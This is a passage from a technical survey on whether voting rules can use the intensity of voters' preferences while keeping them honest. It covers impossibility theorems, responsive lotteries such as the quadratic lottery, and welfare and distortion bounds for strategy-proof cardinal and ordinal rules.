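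Correlated preferences undermine the argument in a different way, because a voter's own preference is then evidence about the others. In another of Schmitz and Tröger's examples, three voters nearly always agree, either all mildly opposing B or all mildly favouring it. Occasionally one dissents, and the dissenter typically cares three times as much as each of the others, enough to outweigh both. A rule that selects B when one or three voters support it, and A when none or two do, lets the dissenter win. Honesty is best on average for each voter because the other two nearly always agree, and whenever they do, the voter gets the option they report preferring.

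This rule yields more expected utility than majority voting, but it is also ordinal. Schmitz and Tröger did not know whether the best rule for correlated preferences ever has to collect intensities. They also call the rule fragile, because a small change in voters' beliefs about one another could remove their reason to be honest.

### Full efficiency requires a dictator

With more than two alternatives, a voter's intensities no longer reduce to a single number, so the averaging argument above does not apply. Kikuchi and Koriyama (2023), in *A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility*, show that an honest rule still cannot make full use of them. Their theorem covers any number of voters and alternatives from two upwards, and rules that use lotteries:

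*Let each voter's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and let their joint distribution have a density and full support. A rule is both ex ante efficient and Bayesian incentive compatible if and only if it is dictatorial.*

A density means that any set of utility combinations with zero volume, such as a single combination, has zero probability. Full support means that every region with positive volume has positive probability. The voters' preferences may be correlated, and some voters may be more likely than others to favour a particular alternative. Ehlers and colleagues had already proved that maximising a weighted sum of utilities is not incentive compatible unless one voter is a dictator, but they assumed that a voter's beliefs about the others do not depend on the voter's own utilities.

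The proof begins with efficiency. Consider all the combinations of expected utilities that rules can give the voters. If two combinations are achievable, a lottery between the two rules achieves any point on the line between them, so the set of achievable combinations is convex. For any efficient point of a convex set, there are weights λ₁ to λₙ, none of them negative and adding up to one, such that no other point has a higher weighted sum. An efficient rule must therefore maximise

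λ₁u₁(x) + λ₂u₂(x) + … + λₙuₙ(x)

for practically every combination of utilities, where uᵢ(x) is voter i's utility from alternative x. In other words, it must work like score voting with weighted ballots. The converse also holds, because a density gives ties zero probability, so that two rules with the same weights practically always agree. A dictatorship is the special case in which one voter has all the weight.

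If there is no dictator, at least two voters have positive weight, so at least one of them has no more than half the total. Suppose this voter, voter 1, has true utilities of (0.7, 0.5, 0.2) for A, B and C but exaggerates by reporting (1, 0.5, 0). Raising the score of A, voter 1's favorite, can change the winner only to A, and lowering the score of C, the worst alternative, can change the winner only from C to something better. The lie therefore never hurts voter 1.

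Exaggerating sometimes helps voter 1. If voter 2 has the same weight and reports (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), the honest totals are 1.0 for A, 1.1 for B and 0.3 for C, so B wins. The exaggerated ballot raises A's total to 1.3, so A wins and voter 1 gains 0.2.

To complete the proof, Kikuchi and Koriyama show that voter 1 always has some chance of such a gain. This step depends on the limit on voter 1's weight. A voter with 90% of the weight who prefers A to everything else by 0.5 gets A whatever the others report, and has no need to exaggerate. But if voter 1 has at most half the weight, the others can match or outweigh any gap that voter 1 reports, so the exaggeration decides the outcome for some combinations of their utilities.

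### What the full-support assumption does

Under full support, those combinations have positive probability, whatever voter 1's own utilities are and however closely they are correlated with the others'. The others' ballots can therefore leave the result close enough for the exaggeration to matter. Since exaggerating never hurts voter 1 and sometimes helps, it is better than honesty on average. Full support also ensures that some voters have room to exaggerate, because their best alternative is worth less than 1 or their worst is worth more than 0.

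Normalised utilities violate this assumption. An honest ballot already has the extreme scores, so voters cannot tell this particular lie. With two alternatives, the only possible ballots are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so majority voting maximises the sum of utilities. It is efficient and strategy-proof and has no dictator, so the theorem's conclusion fails in this case.

With three alternatives, a voter can still misstate the utility of the middle one. Suppose voter 1 ranks the alternatives A, B, C and voter 2 ranks them C, B, A. Each values B at some number between 0 and 1, with every number equally likely. The totals for A and C are always 1, so a rule that maximises the sum selects B if the two values for B add up to more than 1. Otherwise it can toss a coin between A and C. If voter 1 values B at b and reports r, B wins with probability r, and voter 1's expected utility is

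r × b + (1 − r) × 0.5.

A voter's best report is 1 if b is above 0.5 and 0 if it is below, so only a voter with b exactly 0.5 has no reason to lie. Kikuchi and Koriyama cite Tilman Börgers and Peter Postl, who in 2009 proved the impossibility for two voters with opposite rankings of three alternatives. The conflict can therefore remain after normalisation, although voters lie in a different way and the impossibility needs a different proof.

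### Exaggeration that leaves everyone worse off

An earlier paper, *The Winner-Take-All Dilemma* (Kikuchi and Koriyama, 2022), treats groups such as the American states as the voters. A state's intensity is its margin, the share of its people who prefer one candidate minus the share who prefer the other. Most states give all their electoral votes to the statewide winner, which amounts to reporting the highest possible intensity every time. If no state has half the total weight, this is the best policy for each state whatever the others do, but all of them would be better off under a different arrangement.

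Kikuchi and Koriyama illustrate this with Florida, New York and Wyoming, assuming that the states' margins are independent and every margin is equally likely. Any two of the three have a majority of the electoral votes. When each state awards its votes as a block, its people have an expected payoff of 0.250, where 1 means that all of them get the candidate they prefer and −1 means that none do. If the three states counted equally and each contributed only its margin, the payoff would be 0.271 in every state. No state would switch alone, because a state that reported its true margin while the others exaggerated would lose influence.

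These results concern full efficiency, but a rule that falls short of it can still make some use of intensities. In *Ordinal versus Cardinal Voting Rules*, Kim designs an incentive compatible cardinal rule that yields higher welfare than any ordinal rule when the alternatives are alike before voters' preferences are known.

### Rescaled utilities

Ehlers and colleagues ask what incentive compatibility implies without assuming efficiency or unanimity. Their voters report utilities that need not be normalised. Reports of (10, 6, 0) and (1, 0.6, 0) express the same preferences among lotteries, but the first voter has ten times as much at stake. They defend using such numbers with cases in which utility has a natural unit. For example, voters choosing the site of a public facility might measure each site's value by the time it would save them.

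Rescaling a utility function means multiplying all its values by the same positive number, adding the same constant to each, or both. The results below describe how the outcome can change with one voter's report while the voter's ranking and the other ballots stay fixed:

| The rule is incentive compatible and … | The outcome cannot depend on … |
|---|---|
| nothing more | the scale of the utilities, except for a negligible set of utility functions |
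| continuous | the scale of the utilities, without exception |
| uniformly continuous | anything but the ranking |

A rule is continuous here if each alternative's chance of being chosen never jumps as the voter's utilities change gradually without changing the voter's ranking. These chances may jump when the ranking changes. The results hold for any set of permitted rankings, including single-peaked ones, provided that voters may have any positive utilities that fit a permitted ranking.

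The proof of the first result uses the voter's expected utility from honesty. Let f(r) be the lottery that follows a report r, and let v·f(r) be its expected utility for a voter with true utilities v. Honesty gives the voter

U(v) = v·f(v),

and incentive compatibility makes this the highest value of v·f(r) over all possible reports. For a fixed report, v·f(r) is a flat plane above the space of possible utilities. U is the upper surface of all these planes, so it is convex, meaning that it may bend upwards but never downwards.

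The slope of this surface with respect to the voter's utility for an alternative is the probability that the alternative wins. If A wins with probability 0.4, raising the voter's utility for A by a tiny amount raises U by 0.4 times that amount. Wherever U is smooth, its slopes therefore determine the whole lottery.

A voter with utilities v and another with 10v agree about all lotteries, so each finds the other's lottery as good as their own, and U(10v) = 10U(v). This relation still holds if A's utility changes slightly for the first voter and by ten times as much for the second. U then also changes by ten times as much for the second voter, so its slope is the same for both. A's chance is therefore the same for both voters, and so are B's and C's. The argument fails only where U has a kink, and a convex function has kinks only on a set of zero volume.

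At a kink the voter is indifferent between two lotteries, so the rule can use the scale of the voter's utilities to choose between them. In an example by Ehlers and colleagues, one lottery gives A, B and C chances of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, and the other gives them 0, 3/4 and 1/4. The voter gets whichever lottery they prefer. A voter with utilities of (2, 1, 0) values both at 0.75, and one with (1, 0.5, 0) values both at 0.375. The rule gives the second lottery to the voter with the larger utilities and the first to the other, and neither has a reason to lie.

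If the rule is continuous, scale has no effect at a kink either. Every utility function at a kink has others arbitrarily close to it where U is smooth and scale has no effect, and the outcome cannot jump between them.

This excludes some natural rules. Suppose each alternative's chance of winning is its share of the total utility voters report. If two voters truthfully report (6, 3, 1) and (1, 3, 6), the chances are 35%, 30% and 35%, and voter 1's expected utility is 3.35. By doubling every number, voter 1 changes the chances to about 43%, 30% and 27% and raises that expected utility to about 3.77. The rule is continuous but sensitive to scale, so it cannot be strategy-proof.

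A rule that ignores scale can still use intensities. It must treat (10, 6, 0) and (1, 0.6, 0) alike, but it may distinguish both from (1, 0.2, 0). Normalising the ballots would also remove scale but keep the relative position of the middle alternative. With only two alternatives, any two utility functions with the same strict ranking differ only in scale, so incentive compatibility makes the rule ordinal without any assumption about continuity.

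### The step to a fully ordinal rule

Ordinary continuity allows the lottery to be more sensitive to small changes in some utility functions than in others. Uniform continuity requires that for any limit on the change in the lottery, however small, there is a single distance such that any two utility functions with the same ranking that are closer together than this distance produce lotteries that differ by no more than the limit.

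Suppose two voters have utilities of (1, 0.2, 0) and (1, 0.8, 0). Multiplying both by 0.001 gives (0.001, 0.0002, 0) and (0.001, 0.0008, 0). Only the scale has changed, so a continuous incentive compatible rule must give each voter the same lottery as before. But the two utility functions now differ by only 0.0006, and further shrinking brings them arbitrarily close. Uniform continuity therefore requires the two voters' lotteries to be the same. This argument works for any two utility functions with the same ranking, so the rule must be ordinal.

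The whole step uses only voters who value every alternative almost equally. Normalised utilities exclude such voters, since the best and worst alternatives are always 1 apart. Without them, a rule can be incentive compatible and uniformly continuous but not ordinal. Ehlers and colleagues themselves give an example, a quadratic lottery in which B's chance is 10% for the first voter above and 40% for the second. *Truthful approximations to range voting* (2013) uses a quadratic lottery to show that, with three alternatives, strategy-proof cardinal rules can guarantee more welfare than ordinal ones.

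Ehlers and colleagues regard this sensitivity near indifference as a defect, because a tiny mistake by a voter who hardly cares could change the lottery substantially. That voter loses almost nothing, but others may lose a good deal. This is a reason to want uniform continuity, but incentive compatibility does not imply it. A designer who accepts some sensitivity to mistakes can keep a rule that responds to intensities.

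Short descriptions of the result often omit this distinction. Ehlers, Majumdar and colleagues left it out of the title of an early version, *Continuous Cardinal Incentive Compatible Mechanisms are Ordinal* (2014). Azrieli and colleagues cite the published article, *Continuity and incentive compatibility in cardinal mechanisms* (2020), as proof that adding a continuity requirement forces a rule to be ordinal. If "ordinal" means that only the ranking of the alternatives matters, the quadratic lottery is a counterexample. The claim is correct if "ordinal" means only that scale has no effect, or if the requirement is uniform continuity. Kikuchi and Koriyama (2023) accurately describe the weaker conclusion that, under continuity, a voter's average chances respond only to changes in how the voter ranks lotteries.

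### Ordinal on average

For strategy-proof rules, these results apply to the outcome, whatever the other voters report. For Bayesian incentive compatible rules, they apply only to a voter's chances of each outcome, averaged over what the others might report. If those averages vary continuously with the voter's utilities, they cannot depend on the scale of the utilities. If they vary uniformly continuously, they depend only on the voter's ranking.

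The outcome under such a rule can still depend on intensities in particular cases, as in the first of Schmitz and Tröger's examples. But if preferences are independent, this dependence doesn't raise expected welfare. As with two alternatives, averaging the outcomes for each combination of rankings produces an ordinal rule with the same average chances. This ordinal rule may treat voters unequally if they differ in advance, which is why intensities could help in the example with high-stakes voters. If scale is the only thing that has no effect, the average chances may still vary with the relative position of the middle alternative, and an ordinal rule may be unable to reproduce them.

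Ehlers and colleagues apply the result to the rule that selects the alternative with the greatest total utility. A voter who doubles every number on their ballot raises their favourite's average chance of winning, at least when they value the other alternatives at almost nothing. The average chances vary continuously but depend on scale, so the rule is not Bayesian incentive compatible.

Ehlers and colleagues' result on average chances needs one more restriction than they state. They allow a voter's beliefs about the other voters to depend in any way on the voter's own utilities. But their formula evaluates a lie using the beliefs that go with the falsely reported utilities, when it should use the voter's actual beliefs. These beliefs are the same only if they do not depend on the voter's utilities.

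Majority voting among three people shows the difference. In this example, a voter who strongly prefers B believes that each of the other two independently has an 80% chance of preferring B, while a voter who mildly prefers B puts each chance at 50%. If everyone reports honestly, the strong supporter expects B to win with probability 0.96 and the mild supporter with probability 0.75. These average chances differ with intensity even though majority voting ignores intensity and is strategy-proof. The formula implies that the mild supporter would gain by claiming to be a strong one, but the claim would not change anyone else's vote. Kikuchi and Koriyama avoid this problem by using the voter's true beliefs to evaluate every lie, so their theorem holds for correlated preferences.

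## The case for partial help: lotteries that elicit intensities

By Hylland's theorem, random dictatorship is the only strategy-proof rule that guarantees a unanimous favourite will win. Dropping that guarantee allows other strategy-proof rules, such as the earlier example that lets one voter choose between B for certain and an even chance of A or C. That rule responds to intensity crudely, by separating voters who value B above 0.5 from those who value it below. A longer menu of lotteries can make finer distinctions.

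Such a menu works because intensities determine which trades a voter would accept. A voter who ranks the alternatives A, B, C and values B at 0.8 would accept a smaller chance of A in return for a smaller chance of C, with B's chance making up the difference. A voter who values B at 0.2 would refuse the same exchange. If a rule offers many exchanges at different rates and carries out those that suit the voter's reported utilities, the voter has no reason to misreport.

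### The quadratic lottery

Feige and Tennenholtz (2011), in *Responsive Lotteries*, constructed lotteries of this kind for a single person. Their quadratic lottery has three alternatives. The person names a favourite, which counts 1, and a worst alternative, which counts 0, and reports a value r between 0 and 1 for the middle one. The chances are:

| Alternative | Chance | r = 0.2 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
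| Favourite | (4 − r²)/6 | 66.0% | 56.0% |
| Middle | (1 + 2r)/6 | 23.3% | 43.3% |
| Worst | (1 − r)²/6 | 10.7% | 0.7% |

To make this a voting rule, we can draw one voter at random, with equal chances, and apply the lottery to that voter's ballot.

Reporting a value of 0.8 instead of 0.2 for the middle alternative shifts ten percentage points of probability to it from the favourite and ten from the worst alternative. For a voter whose true value for the middle alternative is a, this change is worth 0.2a − 0.1. A voter with a = 0.8 gains 0.06 and a voter with a = 0.2 loses 0.06, so both prefer the lottery they get by reporting honestly.

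The same holds for every other pair of values. A voter with true value a who reports r has an expected utility of

(4 − r²)/6 + a(1 + 2r)/6 = (4 + a + 2ar − r²)/6.

Honesty, r = a, yields (4 + a + a²)/6. The lie therefore costs the voter

(a² − 2ar + r²)/6 = (a − r)²/6,

which is positive unless r equals a. A false ranking doesn't help either. Whatever the value of r, the alternative in first place has a chance of at least 1/2, the one in second place between 1/6 and 1/2, and the one in last place at most 1/6. Putting the alternatives in their true order while keeping r the same can only move probability towards ones the voter likes better.

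This works because of the proportions in which the lottery shifts probability. When r rises slightly, the middle alternative gains some probability, with a share r coming from the favourite and 1 − r from the worst. A voter whose true value is r is indifferent to this exchange, because that is what a utility of r means. A voter with a higher true value wants to raise r further, and one with a lower true value wants to reduce it. Feige and Tennenholtz show that honesty is the only best report under any smooth lottery with these proportions, as long as the middle alternative's chance rises with r and the chances stay in the order of the ranking. The quadratic lottery in the example by Ehlers and colleagues has the same proportions but different constants.

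Another member of the family, the cubic lottery, gives the favourite a chance of (6 − 2r³)/8 and the middle alternative (1 + 3r²)/8. At r = 0.2 the favourite has a 75% chance, compared with 66% under the quadratic lottery. But the cubic lottery deters lying less at low values. A lie lowers the voter's expected utility by (a − r)²(a + 2r)/8, so a voter who values the middle alternative at 0 but reports 0.2 loses only 0.002, less than a third of the loss under the quadratic lottery.

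Even under the quadratic lottery the losses are small. With an error of 0.1, the voter loses 1/600 of the difference between their best and worst alternatives. In an electorate of 1,000, where each ballot has one chance in 1,000 of counting, the expected loss from an error of 0.6 is 0.00006 of that difference. Honesty is still strictly best, but a voter who finds it tedious to work out an exact number loses little by guessing.

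Voters may also regret reporting honestly. Unless r is 1, the worst alternative can win, and a voter who sees it win may wish they had reported 1, which would have ruled it out. Feige and Tennenholtz suggest sometimes ignoring the ballot and picking an alternative at random. No report could then have ruled out the worst alternative, so voters would have less reason to regret their honesty, but bad outcomes would be more common.

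For larger numbers of alternatives, they propose either drawing three at random and applying a three-alternative lottery to those, or using what they call the spherical rule. This rule's menu consists of lotteries on the surface of a sphere within the space of possible lotteries, and the voter gets the one with the highest expected utility. Since the surface is curved everywhere, voters with different normalised utilities have different best lotteries. The sphere has to fit inside the space of lotteries, so with m alternatives the favourite's chance is never more than 2/m.

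### The cost in unanimity

If every voter ranks A first, the quadratic lottery picks A with a probability between 1/2 and 2/3. The rule therefore violates unanimity, so Hylland's theorem doesn't apply. Any rule that draws one voter and rewards an exact report must violate unanimity to some degree. If that voter's favourite always won, the rest of the ballot would have no effect, and the voter would have no reason to fill it in carefully.

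The designer can make the violation of unanimity as small as they like. Suppose the rule uses random dictatorship 99% of the time and the quadratic lottery otherwise. It is still strategy-proof, and a unanimous favourite wins with a probability of at least 99.5%. Hylland's conclusion fails because the chances of winning still vary with intensity. But the rule is now close to random dictatorship, so intensities affect the outcome only a hundredth as much as they do under the quadratic lottery alone, and a voter loses only a hundredth as much by misreporting them.

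Feige and Tennenholtz also describe a way to use honest reports without deciding everything by lottery. A company wants to give its employees gift certificates for one of two store chains, and it gets a discount if nearly all of them are for the same chain. It could offer a few employees a lottery whose prizes are a certificate for either chain, $50 in cash and $100 in cash, give each of them whatever they win, and use their reports to choose the chain for everyone else. These employees have no reason to lie if they don't care what their colleagues get, and in a large firm the choice would be close to the best one. The method does not work for choosing the site of a hospital, because the result would also affect the voters in the sample, who could exaggerate to influence it.

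Economists had found other strategy-proof cardinal rules before 2011. *Truthful approximations to range voting*, by Aris Filos-Ratsikas and Peter Bro Miltersen, credits Xavier Freixas with 1984 examples in which a cardinal rule gives voters a better result than any ordinal rule can. The large class of rules that van der Stel, Bogomolnaia and Barberà published in 1998 includes counterexamples to several natural guesses about what all strategy-proof cardinal rules look like.

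If only one voter's ballot matters, a truthful rule must give that voter their preferred lottery from some fixed menu. Rules that combine several ballots are harder to characterise. Gibbard's 1978 classification does not extend to rules that ask voters for exact utilities, and as of 2014, Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen described a full characterisation of truthful cardinal rules as an open problem. This matters for the welfare results below, because nobody can search systematically through a set of rules without a description of it.

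Cardinal rules can also behave in ways that strategy-proof ordinal rules cannot. Bhaskar and Ghosh (2018), in *On the Welfare of Cardinal Voting Mechanisms*, constructed a class of strategy-proof "hyperspherical" rules under which swapping two neighbouring alternatives on a ballot can change the chances of the others, and can even lower the chance of the one that moves up. Under the spherical rule, with utilities of (1, 0.99, 0.01, 0) for alternatives A, B, C and D, B has about a 39% chance. With (0.99, 1, 0.98, 0), B moves above A and the ranking is otherwise unchanged, yet B's chance is only about 34%, because C is now nearly as good and takes some of the probability.

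### Welfare with three alternatives

A small example shows where the gain comes from. Three voters rank three alternatives ABC, BCA and CAB, and each values their first choice at 1 and their last at 0. An ordinal rule that treats all voters and all alternatives alike must give each alternative a one-third chance. Suppose the first two voters value their second choices at almost 0, while the third values A almost as much as C. The total values are then about 2 for A and 1 each for B and C, so the ordinal rule achieves an expected total of 4/3, or 67% of the maximum. The quadratic lottery achieves 72%, because the third voter's ballot now gives A a one-half chance, which raises A's overall chance to 44%.

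Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen compare rules by their welfare ratio, the worst-case share of the best welfare, with every voter's utilities running from 0 to 1. For large electorates, two kinds of situation pull in opposite directions:

- *Compromise.* Half the voters rank B first and half rank C first, but everyone values A at almost 1.
- *Single-minded voters.* About 74.5% of the voters value only A, and the rest divide equally between those who value only B and those who value only C.

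The table shows the share of the highest possible welfare that four strategy-proof rules achieve in each situation. The ordinal mixture draws a voter, then selects their favourite 49% of the time and otherwise tosses a coin between their top two. The cardinal mixture uses random dictatorship 29% of the time and the quadratic lottery 71% of the time. In the second situation, A's supporters are equally split on their second choice, and everyone else ranks A last.

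| Rule | Compromise | Single-minded voters | Welfare ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | 50% | 79% | about 0.50 |
| Ordinal mixture | 63% | 63% | above 0.610 |
| Quadratic lottery | 75% | 62% | 0.618 |
| Cardinal mixture | 68% | 67% | above 0.660 |

Random dictatorship never selects the compromise. An ordinal rule can do so by giving second choices a better chance, but it must then give them the same chance even when they are worthless. The quadratic lottery gives a second choice a one-half chance when it is a good compromise and a one-sixth chance when it is worthless. But single-minded voters get their favourite only two-thirds of the time, so mixing in some random dictatorship helps.

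The quadratic lottery's welfare ratio is exactly (√5 − 1)/2, the golden ratio, and the single-minded case attains it. If a share s of the voters value only A and the rest divide as above, A wins with probability 1/6 + s/2, and the share of the best welfare that the lottery achieves is

3s/4 + 5/(12s) − 1/2.

This is lowest when s is √5/3, or about 74.5%.

Other ordinal rules do slightly better than the mixture in the table. Adding a 5.7% chance of a majority vote between two random alternatives raises the guarantee to 0.616, and Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen prove that no strategy-proof ordinal rule can exceed 0.641. The cardinal mixture's worst-case guarantee is therefore at least 1.9 percentage points higher than that of any strategy-proof ordinal rule.

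Their method uses Gibbard's 1977 theorem, which reduces the ordinal rules worth considering to mixtures of a few simple ones. The designer picks a mixture, an imaginary opponent picks the voters' utilities, and the designer's best guarantee is the value of this game. The opponent needs only utilities close to 0 or 1, because changing a middle alternative's utility without changing the voter's ranking doesn't affect an ordinal rule's lottery. As that utility increases, the share of welfare either only rises or only falls, so it is lowest at an extreme. Five difficult combinations of utilities, each with 23,000 voters, were enough to establish the limit of 0.641.

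The best possible guarantee for cardinal rules is unknown. Rules that draw a single voter cannot exceed 0.75, and no strategy-proof rule reaches 0.94. The second limit has a short proof. Let three voters have utilities of (0.7, 1, 0), (0.8, 1, 0) and (0.8, 0, 1) for A, B and C. The total utilities are 2.3, 2 and 1. To achieve 94% of 2.3, a rule must give A at least a 54% chance, so voter 1, who prefers B, has an expected utility of at most 0.54 × 0.7 + 0.46 = 0.838.

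Now suppose that voter 1 values A at almost 0 instead, which makes B the best alternative with a total of 2. If the rule then gives the alternatives chances of p, q and s, achieving 94% requires

1.6p + 2q + s ≥ 1.88.

Voter 1 with the original utilities must not gain by submitting this second ballot, so 0.7p + q is at most 0.838. Subtracting that from the inequality above leaves 0.9p + q + s ≥ 1.042, which is impossible because the three chances add up to 1. The gap between 0.660 and 0.94 is wide because there is no characterisation. A rule that combines several voters' intensities might do much better than the quadratic lottery, or hardly better.

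### Many alternatives

Every known guarantee shrinks as the number of alternatives grows. Picking one of m alternatives at random secures a share of about 1/m, and random dictatorship does no better, ignoring constant factors. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen improved on this with an ordinal rule that secures at least 0.37m^(−3/4). Three times out of four, the rule picks an alternative at random. Otherwise, it draws a voter at random and picks at random from that voter's top √m alternatives.

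They also proved that strategy-proof rules cannot beat the order m^(−2/3) if they are ordinal or rely on one randomly drawn voter, as the quadratic lottery does. An example with a compromise and 1,000 other alternatives shows why. Each of 1,000 voters has a different favourite among the others and values everything else at almost nothing. Another 100 voters each value ten of the others at almost 1, with no overlap between their lists, and the compromise slightly less. The compromise has a total value of about 100, and no other alternative has more than about 2.

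A rule that draws one voter rarely selects the compromise. The chance of drawing one of the 100 voters who like it is only 1/11. Even then, a rule that treats the alternatives alike cannot give the compromise a better chance than any of the ten alternatives the voter ranks above it, because otherwise the voter would swap the two on the ballot. The compromise therefore wins with probability at most 1/11 when such a voter is drawn. Including the small chance it may get from the other voters, it wins less than 1% of the time, and the group gets at most about 3% of the best welfare. Intensities don't help here because they show only that the voter is nearly indifferent between eleven alternatives.

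Lee (2013), in *Maximization of Relative Social Welfare on Truthful Cardinal Voting Schemes*, found a rule that matches the limit. Half the time, the rule is random dictatorship, which picks a random voter's favourite. The other half, it draws a voter and picks at random from that voter's top m^(1/3) of the m alternatives, which would be the top ten out of 1,000. Random dictatorship handles cases where most voters care only about their favourite, and the short list gives compromise alternatives a chance of winning.

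The rule in Lee's paper uses only rankings, so despite its title, the paper does not show that intensities help. Lee concludes that no better voting scheme is possible, but the limit covers only ordinal rules and those that rely on a single voter. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen leave open whether a cardinal rule that combines ballots could exceed it. They do give a limit for all strategy-proof rules when voters may be indifferent between alternatives and the alternatives vastly outnumber the voters. In that case, the welfare ratio is at most of order log log m / log m, which also tends to zero, though very slowly.

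### A different scale

Bhaskar and Ghosh state their results as distortion, the inverse of the welfare ratio, so lower is better. They find that even with full utility reports, every strategy-proof rule has distortion at least of order √m. Distortion is at least of order m for rules that satisfy unanimity, and of order mn for deterministic rules.

A distortion of √m corresponds to a welfare ratio of m^(−1/2). Although this is larger than the m^(−2/3) above, the two bounds are not comparable because the papers normalise utilities differently. Bhaskar and Ghosh scale each voter's utilities to add up to 1 (the unit-sum convention), whereas Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen set the best alternative at 1 and the worst at 0. Under unit-sum, a voter who likes eleven alternatives equally, and no others, values each at 1/11. In the example with 1,001 alternatives, the compromise's total then drops from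 100 to about 9, and the others' totals drop from about 2 to 1.1. The compromise is therefore worth about eight times as much as each rival under unit-sum, instead of about fifty times.

Dictatorship shows the same effect. Suppose there are ten alternatives and 100 voters. The dictator barely prefers A to the rest, and everyone else cares only about B. With unit-sum utilities, A is worth about 0.1 to the dictator and nothing to anyone else, while B's total is about 99, so the distortion is nearly 1,000. If each voter's utilities are instead scaled to run from 0 to 1, A is worth 1 to the dictator and the distortion cannot exceed 100.

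The bound under unanimity arises because random dictatorship takes no account of second choices, even when all voters share one. If each voter has a different favourite worth slightly more than 1/2, and they all value the same second choice at slightly less than 1/2, that second choice is worth about m − 1 times as much in total as whichever favourite wins.

In the unit-sum setting, intensities seem to add very little to what a strategy-proof rule can guarantee. Ordinal rules already achieve a distortion of order √(m log m), only a factor of √(log m) above the limit for all strategy-proof rules. *Revisiting the Distortion of Distributed Voting* (2023) notes that point-voting schemes can achieve this. These schemes pick a voter at random and elect the candidate in each place of that voter's ranking with a fixed probability. Bhaskar and Ghosh's hyperspherical rules use the full utilities but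 guarantee the same order of distortion. They then study rules that are only approximately strategy-proof.

### What intensities add when voters are honest

If voters reported their full utilities honestly, the rule could select the alternative with the highest total utility, and the distortion would be 1. If the rule has only honest rankings, the best distortion it can achieve using lotteries is of order √m when utilities are unit-sum, according to *Voting with Intensive Preferences* by Kahng, Latifian and Shah. Strategy-proof ordinal rules already achieve almost this. In this setting, then, requiring honesty adds little distortion when the designer collects only rankings. The large loss comes from not having honest intensities.

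Ballots that reveal only a little about intensity cannot achieve all of that potential gain. Kahng and colleagues study ballots on which voters rank the alternatives and mark where their utility drops sharply. A mark means that the next alternative is worth at most a fraction α of the one before it. Even if voters must mark every such drop and do so honestly, rules that use lotteries cannot guarantee a worst-case distortion below order √m, whatever α the designer chooses. For deterministic rules, rankings alone lead to a distortion of order m², and it is an open question whether mandatory marks can improve on that.

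The marks do help when utilities have a common unit. Abbaszadeh, Ansarifar and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities*, treat voters and alternatives as points in space and measure a voter's dissatisfaction by the distance to the winner. Distortion here is the worst-case ratio of the total distance to the smallest possible total. The best distortion that rules without chance can guarantee from rankings alone is 3. A mark here means that the preferred alternative is at most α times as far away as the next one.

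When α is 1/3 and every voter's first mark comes directly after their second choice, a rule from Abbaszadeh and colleagues guarantees a distortion of 7/3, or about 2.33. The missing mark after the first choice gives the rule as much information as the mark after the second, because it shows that the top two alternatives are at fairly similar distances. Most of the gain can disappear under other patterns of marks. With α at 1/3, ten alternatives and no restriction on where the marks fall, no deterministic rule can guarantee a distortion below 2.98.

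The improvement also depends on voters marking every large gap. If marking is voluntary, the best guarantee returns to 3, since voters might mark nothing. These rules also assume that voters are honest. They are deterministic, and every deterministic strategy-proof rule is ordinal, so a strategy-proof version would have to ignore the marks.

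## The case for partial help: rules built on known odds

Kikuchi and Koriyama proved that a Bayesian incentive compatible rule cannot make full use of intensities unless it has a dictator. Their theorem leaves open how far short of full efficiency a rule without a dictator must fall. If the shortfall is small, it makes more sense to compare cardinal rules with the ordinal rules a designer would otherwise use than with full efficiency.

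Such rules work only if the designer and the voters know how likely each preference is. This knowledge also lets the designer maximise expected welfare and accept poor results in rare cases, whereas the welfare ratio of a strategy-proof rule measures its worst case over all possible utilities.

### Two voters and a compromise

*Efficient Compromising* (Börgers and Postl, 2009) studies a couple choosing a restaurant. Voter 1 prefers Italian (A) to English (B) and English to Chinese (C), and voter 2 has the opposite ranking. Both voters and the designer of the rule know these rankings. Each voter values their favourite at 1 and their least favourite at 0. Only the voter knows the value they attach to B, which is t₁ for voter 1 and t₂ for voter 2. The two values are independent and follow the same known distribution.

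As in the earlier example with these rankings, if both voters count equally, the efficient rule selects B whenever t₁ + t₂ exceeds 1. Otherwise A and C are equally good, each with a total value of 1. Breaking the tie by a coin toss leads voters to exaggerate, but another method might not.

The designer must make voters give something up for the compromise, B. As under the quadratic lottery, a voter who reports a higher value for B gets it more often but loses some chance of their favourite. Börgers and Postl compare the compromise to a public good that both voters enjoy and contribute to by giving up chances of getting their favourites.

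The trouble is that these chances run out. Suppose every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Under the efficient rule, a voter who reports t gets B with probability t, since that is the chance that the other voter's value is above 1 − t. Raising the report slightly, by d, adds d to B's chance. For honesty to be best, it must also lower the favourite's chance by t × d. Between a report of t and a report of 1, these reductions add up to (1 − t²)/2. A voter who reports 1 is certain to get B and has no chance of getting their favourite, so a voter who reports t must get their favourite with probability

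(1 − t²)/2.

The average of this over all values of t is 1/3. A and C must therefore each win a third of the time, while B wins half the time. These chances add up to 7/6, which is impossible.

Börgers and Postl prove the result for any distribution whose density is positive everywhere from 0 to 1. They imagine a rule that gives A a chance of 1 − t₂ and C a chance of 1 − t₁ whenever it rejects B. Voter 1 would then choose between B, worth t₁, and a 1 − t₂ chance of A, and would prefer B exactly when t₁ + t₂ is more than 1. Honesty would be best for both voters. But with values of 0.3 and 0.4, A would need a 60% chance and C a 70% chance, which add up to 130%. Any efficient rule that kept voters honest would have to match the average chances of this impossible rule.

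If voter 1 counts for more than voter 2, the efficient rule fails for a simpler reason. It never selects C, voter 2's favourite, because A is always better under the designer's weighting. Since voter 2 has no chance of getting C, they will always report 1 to make B more likely.

### What the second-best rule gives up

To find the second-best rule, Börgers and Postl divided the range of values into 80 equal steps and searched by computer for the incentive compatible rule with the highest expected welfare. With equal weights and all values equally likely, this rule selects B in the same cases as the efficient rule, except when one voter values B at almost nothing and the other at almost 1. The second-best rule never selects B if either voter values it at 11/160 (about 0.07) or less. Its expected welfare is about 0.015% lower than the efficient rule's.

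A simpler rule comes close to this. It selects B if the two values add up to at least 1 and neither is below about 0.087. With values of 0.05 and 0.97, for example, the rule selects A even though B's total is 1.02. Such cases arise less than 1% of the time, and choosing B in them would add only about 0.03 to the total on average, so the loss is about 0.019%.

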